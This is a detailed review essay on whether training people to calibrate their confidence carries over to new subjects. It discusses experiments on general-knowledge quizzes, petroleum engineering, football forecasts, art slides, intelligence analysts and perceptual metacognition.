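In their second experiment, Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested whether feedback on a quiz would affect people's confidence in their memory of an event. They showed students a film clip of just over three minutes and then gave them 50 four-option general-knowledge questions. Two days later, 96 of the students came back and answered 50 questions about the clip. The researchers had used pilot tests to make the two sets equally hard, and the students got 47% of the first set and 50% of the second right. A correction to confidence that suited the quiz should therefore have suited the film questions.

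The training was a notice on the first page of the film questionnaire. The researchers matched students in threes by their calibration on the quiz, then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read that the researchers had scored their quiz and found them to be overconfident. Another read that most people tend to be overconfident. The control group read only that the questions were about the video.

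Students who read either warning had a mean confidence of 56% on the film questions and were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 69% and 17 points in the control group. Overconfidence was 2 points among those who read that they themselves had been overconfident and 10 points among those who read about people in general, though the evidence for a difference between the two warnings was marginal.

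Bornstein and Zickafoose found no improvement in discrimination or calibration. The calibration result is odd, because an 11-point fall in overconfidence should reduce calibration error.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a change in calibration. If every answer was 17 points too confident in the control group and 6 points too confident in the other groups, calibration error would fall by 0.025, from about 0.029 to 0.004. The students' individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, so a drop of that size could easily go undetected among 96 people. The scores are also hard to interpret. They averaged about 0.26, which implies a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of around 50 points, although mean overconfidence was only 10 points. An average of 0.26 is closer to what the whole Brier score would usually be than to its calibration part. The experiment is good evidence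 that a warning about overconfidence can affect answers on a new subject, but weak evidence that calibration stayed the same.

It is also surprising that a warning worked at all, because the earlier research that Perceptronics summarised had found that simply warning people about overconfidence, or urging them to be careful, did not reduce it.

### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

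In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment to test whether calibration training transfers to a professional subject. Oil companies employ engineers and geoscientists in many specialities, and one general course in calibration would take much less work than a separate course for each. The researchers recruited 54 current and recent students of petroleum engineering at the University of Adelaide. To keep the format the same across subjects, they asked for 80% ranges on both general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, and petroleum questions, such as how many times stiffer a certain kind of sandstone is than coal.

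All the students first answered 30 general-knowledge questions. The researchers divided them into two groups with similar scores and emailed each student in one group a document about their results. In it, they explained overconfidence, plotted the student's ranges against the true answers, compared the student with the others, and encouraged wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 new general-knowledge questions and 20 questions about petroleum engineering.

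The training clearly improved calibration on general knowledge. The trained group's ranges contained the true value 42% of the time before the feedback and 59% afterwards, still far from 80%. The control group's ranges contained it about half the time on every test.

On the petroleum questions, the trained group's ranges contained the true value 50% of the time. The control group did very slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = .87), so by this comparison nothing had carried over. Babadimas and colleagues also compared the trained students' petroleum score with the same students' score on their first test. They found a statistically significant gain, from 42% to 50%, which would mean that about half of the improvement on general knowledge had carried over.

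The two results disagree because the trained group started slightly behind the control group. A fair estimate of transfer is how much more the trained students gained than the controls did. Since the two groups finished almost level on the petroleum questions, the difference in their gains almost exactly equals the gap between them on the first test, before any training. That gap could easily have come from chance (p = .36). If the trained group's low first score was partly bad luck, we would expect its members to do better next time even without training. The 8-point gain is therefore poor evidence of transfer.

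Comparing the trained group with its own first test is also valid only if the petroleum questions were as hard as the general ones. The control group's similar scores support this, but 29 people answering 20 or 30 questions per test is too small a sample to establish it.

Students in the control group were also more likely to have already received calibration training (72%, compared with 40% of the trained group). If that earlier training had helped with petroleum questions, it would have raised the control group's score and hidden some of the transfer. Babadimas and colleagues found no sign of this. Students did about equally well whatever their previous experience, which also suggests that the earlier training had left no lasting benefit.

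Two students in the trained group got fewer than three out of four questions right on a short quiz about the feedback document. The researchers decided that they had not read it and moved them to the control group. They admitted that excluding the two might have been better, but the sample was already small. Moving them upset the balance between the groups and removed the least attentive students from the trained one, which probably made the training look a little better than it was. This might explain a small part of the gain on general knowledge, but it is unlikely to explain why the trained group did no better than the controls on petroleum.

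With so few people, the experiment can't rule out moderate transfer. Complete transfer is much less likely, because the trained students did significantly worse on the petroleum questions than on the general-knowledge questions they answered after training.

### From an app to football forecasts

The most encouraging result comes from forecasts of real events. For *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice ran a tournament in which 153 business school students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The app's generic calibration training took less than 30 minutes. The researchers reported that the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy.

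In three experiments, Fischhoff and Don MacGregor tested whether people's confidence differs between predictions, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and answers to factual questions. People predicted elections, sporting contests and other events of the coming month. Perceptronics reported that these predictions showed almost the same pattern of confidence as answers to factual questions of similar difficulty. A lesson about confidence learned from one kind of question could therefore plausibly apply to the other.

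Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the students using coarsened exact matching. In this method, researchers group people into broad bands on measured characteristics, such as age or earlier test scores. They then compare trained people only with untrained people in the same combination of bands, and leave out anyone without a counterpart. If, for example, older students were more likely to receive the training and were also better forecasters, matching on age would stop the researchers from crediting the training with the effect of age.

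But matching can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure. Suppose the students who followed football most closely were also the most willing to work through a demanding exercise. If nobody had recorded their interest in football, the trained group would forecast better even if the training was useless. Random assignment balances such differences on average, including those nobody has thought of. Matching also leaves some differences within each band, and dropping people who have no counterpart shrinks the sample.

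The benefit came from the more challenging version of the training, and testing more than one version raises the chance of finding an effect by luck. Anyone who had learned to state lower probabilities would also do better in a season with many upsets, so the tournament is worth repeating in another season and with another sport. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

### Do people fail to see that the lesson applies?

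Babadimas and colleagues attribute the missing transfer to recognition failure, where learners don't notice that a new problem has the same structure as one they have practised. The idea comes from research on reasoning by analogy. In an example from psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then have to work out how a doctor can destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The doctor can aim weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour, but many people don't think of this until someone suggests that the story might help.

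In the same way, a student who has learned to give wider ranges about the Nile may not realise that a question about sandstone calls for wider ranges too. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that people think differently about a subject they have studied, so what they learn outside it doesn't come to mind. Another possibility, which would not be a recognition failure, is that the students saw the connection but rejected it because they assumed overconfidence was a problem only on subjects they didn't know well.

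Some details of the experiment are hard to reconcile with recognition failure, because they gave these students more reason than most learners have to see that the lesson applied. The petroleum test asked for 80% ranges, as the other two tests did. The students received it straight after the feedback document, together with the new general-knowledge test. The document also offered advice on the remaining tests, which included the petroleum test.

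Babadimas and colleagues propose testing why training doesn't carry over by explicitly telling people to use it on the new subject. If they then do better, the obstacle was that they hadn't recognized that the training applied; otherwise, the training itself must be too narrow.

Bornstein and Zickafoose unintentionally ran something close to this test. They printed their warning at the top of the new questionnaire, so the students didn't have to make the connection themselves, and the students' confidence fell. This fits the theory, although the evidence would be stronger if other students had read the same warning right after the quiz, two days before the film questions, and had then ignored it. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that recognition failure may also explain the limits of what Bornstein and Zickafoose found. That seems less likely, because the students did apply the warning to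 the new subject, but it didn't help them decide which of their answers to doubt.

Recognition failure also can't fully explain why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training didn't improve calibration on range questions. Someone who saw that both tasks were about overconfidence would still have to work out how much wider to make the ranges, and the feedback on choice questions didn't include that information. An older theory, from Edward Thorndike, fits this case better. He argued early in the twentieth century that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. Choice questions with two options and with four have a lot in common, including the need to put a number on one's certainty, which range questions don't require.

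If recognition is the main obstacle, varied practice should help. People who have worked on several problems that look different but share a structure can see what the problems have in common, and Gick and Holyoak found that more than one example made transfer more likely. Calibration research offers only indirect evidence for this. Adams and Adams trained people on several different tasks, and Babadimas and colleagues describe the resulting transfer as moderate. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people on one kind of question and found that they improved on some closely related tasks but not on two others. The contrast hints that variety helps, but it is not clear-cut, and the experiments also differed in other ways. A proper test would give some people varied practice and others the same amount of practice on a single task, but none of these researchers ran one.

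The retest of the trained group suggests that variety in difficulty may matter as much as variety in subject. The group had trained on questions they answered correctly about two thirds of the time, and they were best calibrated on questions of about that difficulty.

Training on more than one question format may not produce a general skill. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. During the course, the analysts answered 200 general-knowledge questions and received feedback on every set. Half the questions offered two choices, and half required a 90% range. The analysts also learned techniques such as assuming their answer is wrong and thinking of reasons why. Kelly and Mandel then tested them in both formats on a narrower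 subject, the populations of large cities. The analysts' ranges improved, but they became even more underconfident on the two-choice questions than they had been before the course.

The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a similar test twice. If the course had taught one general skill, the analysts who improved most in one format should also have tended to improve in the other, but Kelly and Mandel found no correlation between the two. With only 20 questions of each kind before and after the course, the measure of each analyst's improvement was noisy, and the study could have missed a weak correlation.

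## Does calibration training teach self-knowledge or only lower confidence?

After their commercial course, the Canadian intelligence analysts gave better ranges but became more underconfident on two-choice questions. Learning how far to trust their own knowledge should have improved both, whereas learning only to be less sure should have helped where they had been overconfident and made their other judgments worse. A simple model of what a trainee learns helps to tell the two apart.

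### A signal and a number

Suppose that each answer comes with an inner signal, s, such as a feeling of certainty, and that the judge turns this signal into a stated probability. The right probability to state is P(correct given s), the share of answers with that signal that prove correct. Untrained judges often state something higher. Performance feedback shows them the gap, and an ideal trainee closes it at every level of the signal. When this trainee moves on to new questions, the error that remains is:

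error at s = P(correct given s) in practice − P(correct given s) on the new questions

Calibration therefore carries over only where the signal means the same thing in both places.

A trainee can stay perfectly calibrated on harder questions. Suppose half of the trainee's practice answers feel strong and half feel weak, and 80% of the strong ones and 60% of the weak ones are right. The trainee learns to report those percentages as confidence. In a harder subject, only a fifth of the answers feel strong, but strong and weak answers are right as often as before, so both confidence levels are still correct. Mean confidence and accuracy both fall from 70% to 64%.

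In another subject, half of the answers feel strong to the trainee, as they did in practice, but only 65% of the strong answers and 55% of the weak ones are right. Mean confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, so the trainee is overconfident by 10 points despite having learned everything there was to learn from the practice questions.

If training changes only the numbers people assign to their feelings of confidence, and stronger feelings still get higher numbers, the AUC stays the same. Similarly, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can always correct a weather forecasting system's calibration (they call it "reliability") after the fact, but no such correction improves its resolution. To give people more self-knowledge, training would have to give them a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones, or one that means the same thing across more subjects.

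### A trainee who subtracts 15 points

A trainee may also learn a much cruder rule, such as subtracting 15 points from every confidence rating, instead of learning which rating to give for each level of the signal.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 65% | 80% | 65% | 15 points over | none |
| Harder subject | 55% | 75% | 60% | 20 points over | 5 points over |
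| Easier subject | 80% | 75% | 60% | 5 points under | 20 points under |

An experimenter who tested this trainee only on the harder subject would see overconfidence fall from 20 points to 5, and might well report that calibration training transfers. On the easier subject, the same habit makes the trainee's calibration error four times as large as before. In both subjects, the trainee is no better than before at telling which answers to doubt.

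Most of the transfer tests described so far used questions on which people started out overconfident, so they could not distinguish a trainee who had only learned to lower their confidence from one who had gained self-knowledge. Better evidence comes from experiments that measured discrimination or included questions on which people were not overconfident.

### Which feedback changes confidence

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared four kinds of feedback. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and before each of the last three they received feedback on their earlier forecasts. One group learned only the outcomes. The others learned about their calibration, their resolution, or statistics from another way of splitting up the Brier score.

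Only calibration feedback helped much. It improved people's calibration and reduced their tendency to overestimate the probability of events. The improvement came all at once, between the second and third sessions. As with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, such a sudden gain suggests that people simply adjusted the probabilities they gave, since a finer sense of their own knowledge would presumably take longer to develop.

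The forecasters' use of numbers fits this interpretation. Those who received any kind of performance feedback switched from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones, and those who received calibration or resolution feedback also used fewer different probabilities. Stone and Opel, who describe the task as judging the outcomes of football games, report that calibration feedback had no effect on discrimination. People who received feedback on their discrimination did not improve on any measure. They learned how well their forecasts separated one outcome from the other, but the feedback included nothing about football that would help them do it better.

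If feedback mainly moves confidence up or down, it should raise confidence when people find they are doing better than they thought and lower it when they find they are doing worse. Stone and Opel describe two experiments that support this. Hal Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and told half of them the answers. On the next 30 questions, those who had seen the answers were slightly underconfident, while the others were overconfident. Lazar Stankov and John Crawford found that people who learned the answers on a vocabulary test became more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that those people had felt they were doing better than they were.

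Confidence can rise even without feedback. *Overconfidence: Feedback and Item Difficulty Effects* (Pulford and Colman, 1997) describes a study in which people predicted the performance of professional baseball players. Their predictions did not improve with practice, but they became more confident, apparently because they assumed that practice had helped.

Pulford and Colman's own experiment found no significant effect of outcome feedback on calibration. They gave 150 undergraduates 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, either all hard, all medium or all easy, and read out the correct answer after each question to half of the students. They kept the difficulty constant because they thought feedback on a mixed set would be of little use. A student who got one question wrong would learn little about the next if it might be much easier. On the hard questions, calibration improved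 in the later part of the test, which they attributed to students noticing for themselves how badly they were doing.

### A lesson in calibration and a lesson in art history

Stone and Opel compared feedback about confidence with teaching about the subject, using 84 students who knew little about art. Each student saw 100 slides before training and 100 afterwards, and for every slide gave the probability that the artwork came from the later of two named periods. Half of the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how many people had placed them correctly in an earlier test.

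The researchers gave 29 students a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of individual advice, especially on avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. Another 30 attended a half-hour lecture on the typical features of each period, kept their notes, and practised on 20 slides. The other 25 received no training.

Stone and Opel report each group's accuracy and overconfidence, which add up to its mean confidence. The figures below are rounded, so some differences are off by a point.

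| Training | Slides | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 75% → 69% | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 77% → 72% | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points |
| Art lecture | Hard | 75% → 90% | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points |
| Art lecture | Easy | 78% → 92% | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points |
| None | Hard | 77% → 77% | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points |
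| None | Easy | 80% → 82% | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points |

Students who received calibration feedback lowered their confidence by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones. They had been overconfident by 19 points on the hard slides and by only 4 on the easy ones, so a student with a good sense of difficulty would have lowered their confidence much more on the hard slides. Their discrimination did not improve on either set.

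The students who received calibration feedback had mostly changed which numbers they used. They rarely answered 0% or 100% and put most of their judgements between 30% and 70%, much as the researchers had advised. The other two groups gave 0% and 100% more often than any other probability, and these were generally their worst-calibrated answers. The researchers' advice suits beginners judging slides of unfamiliar art, but it would be bad for someone who knew the subject well enough to be certain.

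The lecture also moved confidence by a similar amount on both sets, but upwards, by 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones. Accuracy on the hard slides rose by about as much, so overconfidence there hardly changed. Accuracy on the easy slides rose by only 7 points, so the students became more overconfident on them.

Stone and Opel think the lecture made the art students feel they knew more than they did, because it presented the features of each period as firm rules. They compare this with a study in which Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students more and more information about a patient called Joseph Kidd. The participants grew more confident in their answers about him, but their accuracy barely improved. The art students, by contrast, had learned something useful. Stone and Opel argue that they had also behaved sensibly, because they knew they had learned something but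 had no way to tell how much.

The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides, where the discrimination index rose from 0.054 to 0.092 but hardly changed in the untrained group. On the easy slides the untrained group also improved, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. But this index measures how well students told later works from earlier ones. The lecture had taught them about art, so there is no reason to expect them to be better at spotting their wrong answers in chemistry.

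Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training. Their results support the separation, but it is less clear that the feedback group had acquired a skill. To test this kind of question, the researchers included easy slides, chosen so that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident. A real gain in skill should then have improved calibration on the hard slides without worsening it on the easy ones. But the students began overconfident on the easy slides too, by 4 points, and ended 2 points underconfident, so lowering their confidence did no harm. If they had started with no overconfidence on the easy slides, the same reduction would have made their calibration worse.

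The result on the easy slides is also uncertain, because the untrained group became less overconfident too, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .21). Even on the hard slides, the difference was borderline (p = .05).

### What the course provider claims

Hubbard Decision Research, the firm of the consultant Douglas Hubbard, sells the analysts' course online as Calibrated Probability Assessments. In a 2016 book on cybersecurity risk, Hubbard and Richard Seiersen write that Hubbard's team has trained well over 1,000 people in half-day workshops. They report that after the fifth test, 80% of participants are ideally calibrated (allowing for chance), another 10% have improved significantly, and the last 10% have not improved at all.

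They have no doubt that the skill carries over to real decisions, and cite an experiment as evidence. In 1997 Hubbard trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, which sold research on information technology. The analysts then judged 20 predictions about their industry, such as whether Intel would release a certain processor by 1 June, and stated their confidence in each answer. Sixteen of the firm's clients, all chief information officers who had not taken the training, did the same. The analysts' confidence turned out to be close to their accuracy, while the clients were very overconfident.

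This tests transfer from quiz questions to forecasts, and the trained group did well. But Hubbard did not assign people to training at random. The analysts, who predict the industry for a living, may have been better calibrated than their clients before the course. And because the clients were overconfident on these questions, an analyst who had learned only to lower their stated confidence by some points would have looked just as good.

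The 80% figure comes from quizzes like those used in training, taken after several rounds of practice and feedback, so it is weak evidence about other subjects. Short quizzes can also miss overconfidence. The target is for 90% of ranges to contain the true value, and the course tells people they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their 20 ranges do. Someone whose ranges contain it only 75% of the time would still reach 14 on nearly four out of five such quizzes.

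### What an independent test found

Kelly and Mandel had no financial or professional ties to Hubbard's firm. The Canadian government bought the course at its regular price after an intelligence organisation that had used it asked for an investigation. The firm's only role in the study was to check the description of the course for accuracy.

The course builds up to a four-step routine. People start with a first estimate, which for range questions should be extremely wide. Then they apply a test that Hubbard calls the equivalent bet. Someone who claims to be 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel with an 80% chance of the same prize. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 80% sure and should lower the number, and if they prefer to bet on the answer, they should raise it. Next, people assume that their answer is wrong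 and think of reasons why. Finally, they adjust the estimate as their earlier results suggest.

In the model's terms, the equivalent bet helps people find a number that matches their signal, but it cannot show whether the signal justifies that number. For example, someone who feels sure that Rome is south of New York will willingly bet on it, even though Rome is farther north.

Much of the course also pushes people toward lower confidence. Kelly and Mandel note that it covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and includes several warnings that people will probably be overconfident, especially at first. Its tables show two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. Thinking of reasons why an answer is wrong may also lower the confidence of people who are already well calibrated.

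The analysts took the first test on city populations about a week before the course and the second usually within a few days of finishing it. Kelly and Mandel measured miscalibration as the size of the gap between an analyst's confidence and accuracy in each format. On the range questions, the gap shrank a great deal. The average improvement was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the analysts' individual changes (effect size d = 1.05). On the two-choice questions, underconfidence grew (d = 0.37). The gap also widened, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .076).

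Average overconfidence across both formats fell from 21 points to 1, but this was because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The published figures imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident by roughly 14 points or more on the ranges, and underconfident by at least 12 on the two-choice questions. Their 90% ranges therefore contained the true value no more than about three quarters of the time, well short of the calibration that Hubbard and Seiersen report for most of their trainees.

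The analysts became more underconfident on the two-choice questions after the course, but not because the questions were easier. They got 80% right before the course and 76% afterwards. Underconfidence is the amount by which accuracy exceeds confidence, so for it to grow while accuracy fell by 4 points, their average confidence must have fallen by more than 4 points.

Kelly and Mandel had expected the analysts to be overconfident in both formats, and call it fortunate that they weren't. The course would have looked highly effective if the study had used only range questions, and harmful if it had used only two-choice questions. They conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence but did not make them better at monitoring their own judgements.

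The weakest part of their argument is the claim that the lack of correlation between improvement in the two formats (r = −0.06) is evidence for a general shift in confidence. If there were such a shift, analysts who accepted the message more fully would have lowered their confidence more than their colleagues in both formats. The changes in bias should then have been correlated, but they were not (r = −0.10). Perhaps all the analysts accepted the message about equally, and the remaining differences between them were only noise. They may also have learned two separate habits, one of starting with very wide ranges and another of avoiding high percentages.

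Kelly and Mandel also did not report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which would have tested self-monitoring more directly. They do report some indirect evidence. After the course, an analyst's ranges tended to be slightly narrower for cities the analyst knew better, but they also contained the true population slightly less often. A judge with good self-knowledge would narrow the range only as far as the extra knowledge allowed. These correlations are small (−0.11 and −0.14), and the second excludes 20 analysts whose ranges contained either all of the true values or none.

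The lack of a control group casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on their direction. Practice may have affected the results. The second set of range questions may also have been easier, because Kelly and Mandel matched the two sets for how familiar the cities were but not for difficulty. Neither problem seems likely to have made the analysts less confident on the two-choice questions. Still, the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and an untrained group taking the same two tests would have made the finding much more secure.

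### Signs of something more than a shift

Some methods seem to change how people judge an answer, not only the confidence they report. In the first experiment in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered ten two-choice questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option. Nobody told them how well they were doing. Overconfidence fell from 9 points to 3, and calibration error from 0.022 to 0.005. The researchers compared this gain with the gain from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 11-session programme, which reduced overconfidence from 6 points to 2.

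Most of that fall came from higher accuracy. The share of right answers rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, while mean confidence dropped by about 2, from 72% to 70%. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own, but it suggests that listing reasons helped somewhat before people chose a confidence level.

In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote down a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Calibration improved significantly only for those who wrote just a reason against. Writing any reason took effort, so extra effort alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The result suggests that people normally think of reasons that support their answer and neglect reasons against it.

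Koriat and colleagues changed how people worked on each question, so their method might carry over to new subjects better than a fixed correction would. A person can look for opposing reasons in any subject they know something about. But the researchers tested people while those people were following the instruction, and did not check whether anyone kept doing it unprompted or in another field. Hubbard's course teaches a similar technique, and the analysts still became more underconfident on two-choice questions. Looking for more reasons to doubt an answer does not help people who are already too unsure.

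*The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004) provides the clearest evidence that people can learn more than how to hedge. People saw time series (sequences of past values, such as monthly sales) and gave ranges that they thought would contain the true value with a given probability. They were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, on new series that differed in noise, scale and whether they had a trend. Bolger and Önkal-Atay checked whether people had simply moved to very wide ranges and very high probabilities, but most of the improvement seemed to come from learning to judge how noisy each series was.

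In the model's terms, those forecasters had found a better signal. They could see how much a series fluctuated, and a series that fluctuates more is harder to predict whatever it describes, so what they learned also applied to the new series. But this was knowledge about time series, and it won't help a forecaster with a question about the population of Lagos, where there are no fluctuations to see.

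### When lowering confidence is good enough

Calibration courses can be defended even if they mostly lower confidence. Overconfidence is common, and overconfident people make better judgements when they are less sure, even if they have gained no self-knowledge. Kelly and Mandel themselves say that an organisation that knows its experts are overconfident may get what it wants from such a course.

The Brier score can be used to work out when this defence holds. If b is a person's overconfidence and d is the amount they subtract from every rating, both written as fractions, their Brier score changes by d² − 2db. The score falls, which is an improvement, when b is more than half of d. A trainee who subtracts 15 points will do better on any subject where they were overconfident by more than 7.5 points, as long as no rating hits the bottom of the scale. For the trainee in the earlier example, the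 score improves by 0.0225 on the practice questions and by 0.0375 on the harder subject, but worsens by 0.0375 on the easier subject.

People who are badly overconfident, as they tend to be when giving ranges, can lower their confidence a lot without overshooting. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard MBA students for ranges that would contain the true value 98% of the time. The ranges missed it 41% of the time before feedback and 23% afterwards. The students could have improved their calibration further by making their ranges much wider, without learning anything about themselves.

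The defence fails when people were well calibrated or underconfident to begin with. A perfectly calibrated judge who takes the same course can only get worse. Professional analysts may be in this position more often than students. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian strategic analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Related work found that their underconfidence was strongest where they were most likely to be held to account. An earlier study of American analysts found a small but consistent bias towards overconfidence, so we cannot assume the direction of the bias even within one profession.

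An organisation may also have no record of whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains why few people in national security track the accuracy of their judgements. Important events are rare, officials seldom put explicit probabilities on their judgements, and the most important judgements are often classified. Without such a record, an agency would have to guess whether its staff needed to be more or less confident.

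Knowing that questions are hard also isn't enough to tell people whether to lower their confidence. On two-choice questions, people who get about 58% right are usually overconfident. In Pulford and Colman's experiment, the students who answered the medium questions also got 58% right, but they were underconfident by 9.5 points. They had to come up with the answers themselves and could state any confidence from 0% to 100%. Anyone who had learned on two-choice questions to subtract points would have been worse calibrated on these, even though they were equally hard as measured by the share of right answers.

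Underconfidence can also do harm that a trainer may overlook. Suppose a minister will approve an operation only if analysts give it at least a 70% chance of success. If an analyst's 80% forecasts are well calibrated but she has learned to report them as 65%, the minister will reject operations that should have gone ahead. Analysts already have a reason to be vague, because it is hard to blame them for a cautious forecast. Training them to be less sure may strengthen the habit.

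An organisation that only wants to shift its analysts' confidence may not need to train them. If it has a record of an analyst's forecasts and their outcomes, it can correct the analyst's next forecast with the kind of statistical adjustment Zhu and Ebert describe. Lichtenstein and colleagues' warning about such formulas would apply, but it applies equally to a correction the analyst has learned.

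## Can people be trained to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and does that transfer?

Calibration training would be more useful than a statistical correction if it made people better at spotting their own wrong answers. Feedback about confidence did not improve discrimination among Stone and Opel's art students or Benson and Önkal's forecasters. But their discrimination scores depended partly on how much they knew about art or football, so the scores might not have revealed a modest gain in knowing which answers to doubt.

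### Holding difficulty constant

Experiments on perception can separate getting better at a task from getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a typical experiment, a person sees two images, says which is brighter, and rates their confidence. As in Gilbert's experiment, the computer adjusts the difficulty to keep everyone near a target, such as 75% correct, so someone whose eyesight improves with practice gets harder images. If a person's confidence starts to separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply, better performance on the task can't be the reason. Someone who is wrong a quarter of the time also makes enough mistakes for researchers to check whether they were less confident when wrong.

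Researchers then analyse confidence separately from accuracy. They measure accuracy with d′, which reflects how well a person can tell the two kinds of image apart, after correcting for any tendency to favour one answer. They also calculate meta-d′, which is the d′ that would have produced the person's confidence ratings if those ratings had used all the information behind the answers. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. Mazancieux and colleagues used the same method to compare people's discrimination across four tasks.

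Suppose Carla gets 80% of her answers right, which gives a d′ of 1.68. Her confidence ratings are only as informative as those of someone who gets 73% right (a d′ of 1.23) and judges their own answers ideally. Carla's efficiency is 1.23 / 1.68, or 0.73. Dan gets 73% right and his ratings are as informative as Carla's, so his efficiency is 1. They are equally good at flagging their mistakes, but Carla has more information and doesn't use all of it in her ratings.

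### Eight sessions of judging brightness

The main evidence that training can improve efficiency comes from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). Of the 102 people who began the online experiment, 61 completed it and passed the researchers' checks. In the first session, they judged which of two images had brighter lines, and which of two they had seen before. They did each task once with words and once with abstract shapes, and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high).

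Everyone then practised judging brightness with either words or shapes, for eight sessions of 270 judgements each. After every 27 judgements, the 29 people in the trained group received points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the 32 in the control group received points for how hard their images had become. In the final session, everyone repeated the original four tasks without feedback. The computer held accuracy near 75% throughout, except on the memory task with words.

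The control group makes this a stronger experiment than most earlier ones. Both groups practiced the same amount and had the same chance of a bonus. By contrast, Carpenter and colleagues note that in an experiment Adams and Adams published in 1958, the people who received feedback were markedly more enthusiastic than the others, so they may simply have tried harder.

The paper doesn't give standardised effect sizes, so the ones below are calculated from its test statistics. They are measured in standard deviations of the individual changes between the first and last sessions.

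| Measure | Change in trained group | Trained group's change minus control group's |
|---|---|---|
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.94 | 1.58 |
| General level of confidence | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The first row is based on one minus the Brier score. Part of the 1.58 came from the control group, whose confidence matched their accuracy less well at the end than at the start. Accuracy did not change in either group.

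Carpenter and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement in the first row came from the changes in each of the other two, and the effect sizes can't be added up to work it out. But confidence changed more than twice as much as efficiency, and higher confidence would have improved the score even without any gain in efficiency. The scoring formula treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always answers "low confidence" (1/3) scores 0.64 on average. If they always answer "high confidence" (2/3) instead, they score 0.81, although neither habit requires them to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Confidence shifted here as it does in most calibration courses, but upward instead of downward.

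The researchers did not think a shift alone could explain the results. When they simulated one by raising the ratings people had given before training, the calibration score went up but efficiency went down. Since efficiency had risen in the real data, they concluded that the trained group had become better at judging their own answers.

The evidence for transfer depends on the measure. The calibration score improved about as much on the memory tasks as on the brightness tasks, and the researchers' analysis favoured equal improvement over unequal improvement by about ten to one. But a confidence shift would have produced the same result, because accuracy was about the same on most of the tasks, so a correction that suited one would have suited the others. The experiment did not include the harder test described in the previous section, in which the new subject calls for a different correction.

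A gain in efficiency would be better evidence of transferable self-knowledge. Efficiency improved about as much with the untrained kind of image as with the trained kind, so people who practised on words seem to have improved on shapes too, and vice versa. But it is unclear whether the gain differed between brightness and memory (the odds were 1.18 to 1). Carpenter and colleagues point out that efficiency on the memory tasks was already high, which left little room for improvement. They also found no sign that people whose calibration improved more on brightness also improved more on memory.

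### Training or a change in the rules?

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, were interested in using this training with people who have schizophrenia. They noticed in the original results that the trained group's confidence had jumped at the start of the second session, before eight sessions of practice could have taught anyone much. They identified two changes between the first and second sessions that might explain the jump.

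One change was that both groups began earning points in the second session. Earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Since both groups earned points, rewards in general can't explain why only one group improved, but only the trained group earned points for their confidence ratings.

Confidence can change without any change in performance. In an experiment reported by Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024) in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, people did three perceptual tasks and received made-up feedback on how they compared with others. They were more confident on tasks where the feedback was good, but no more accurate.

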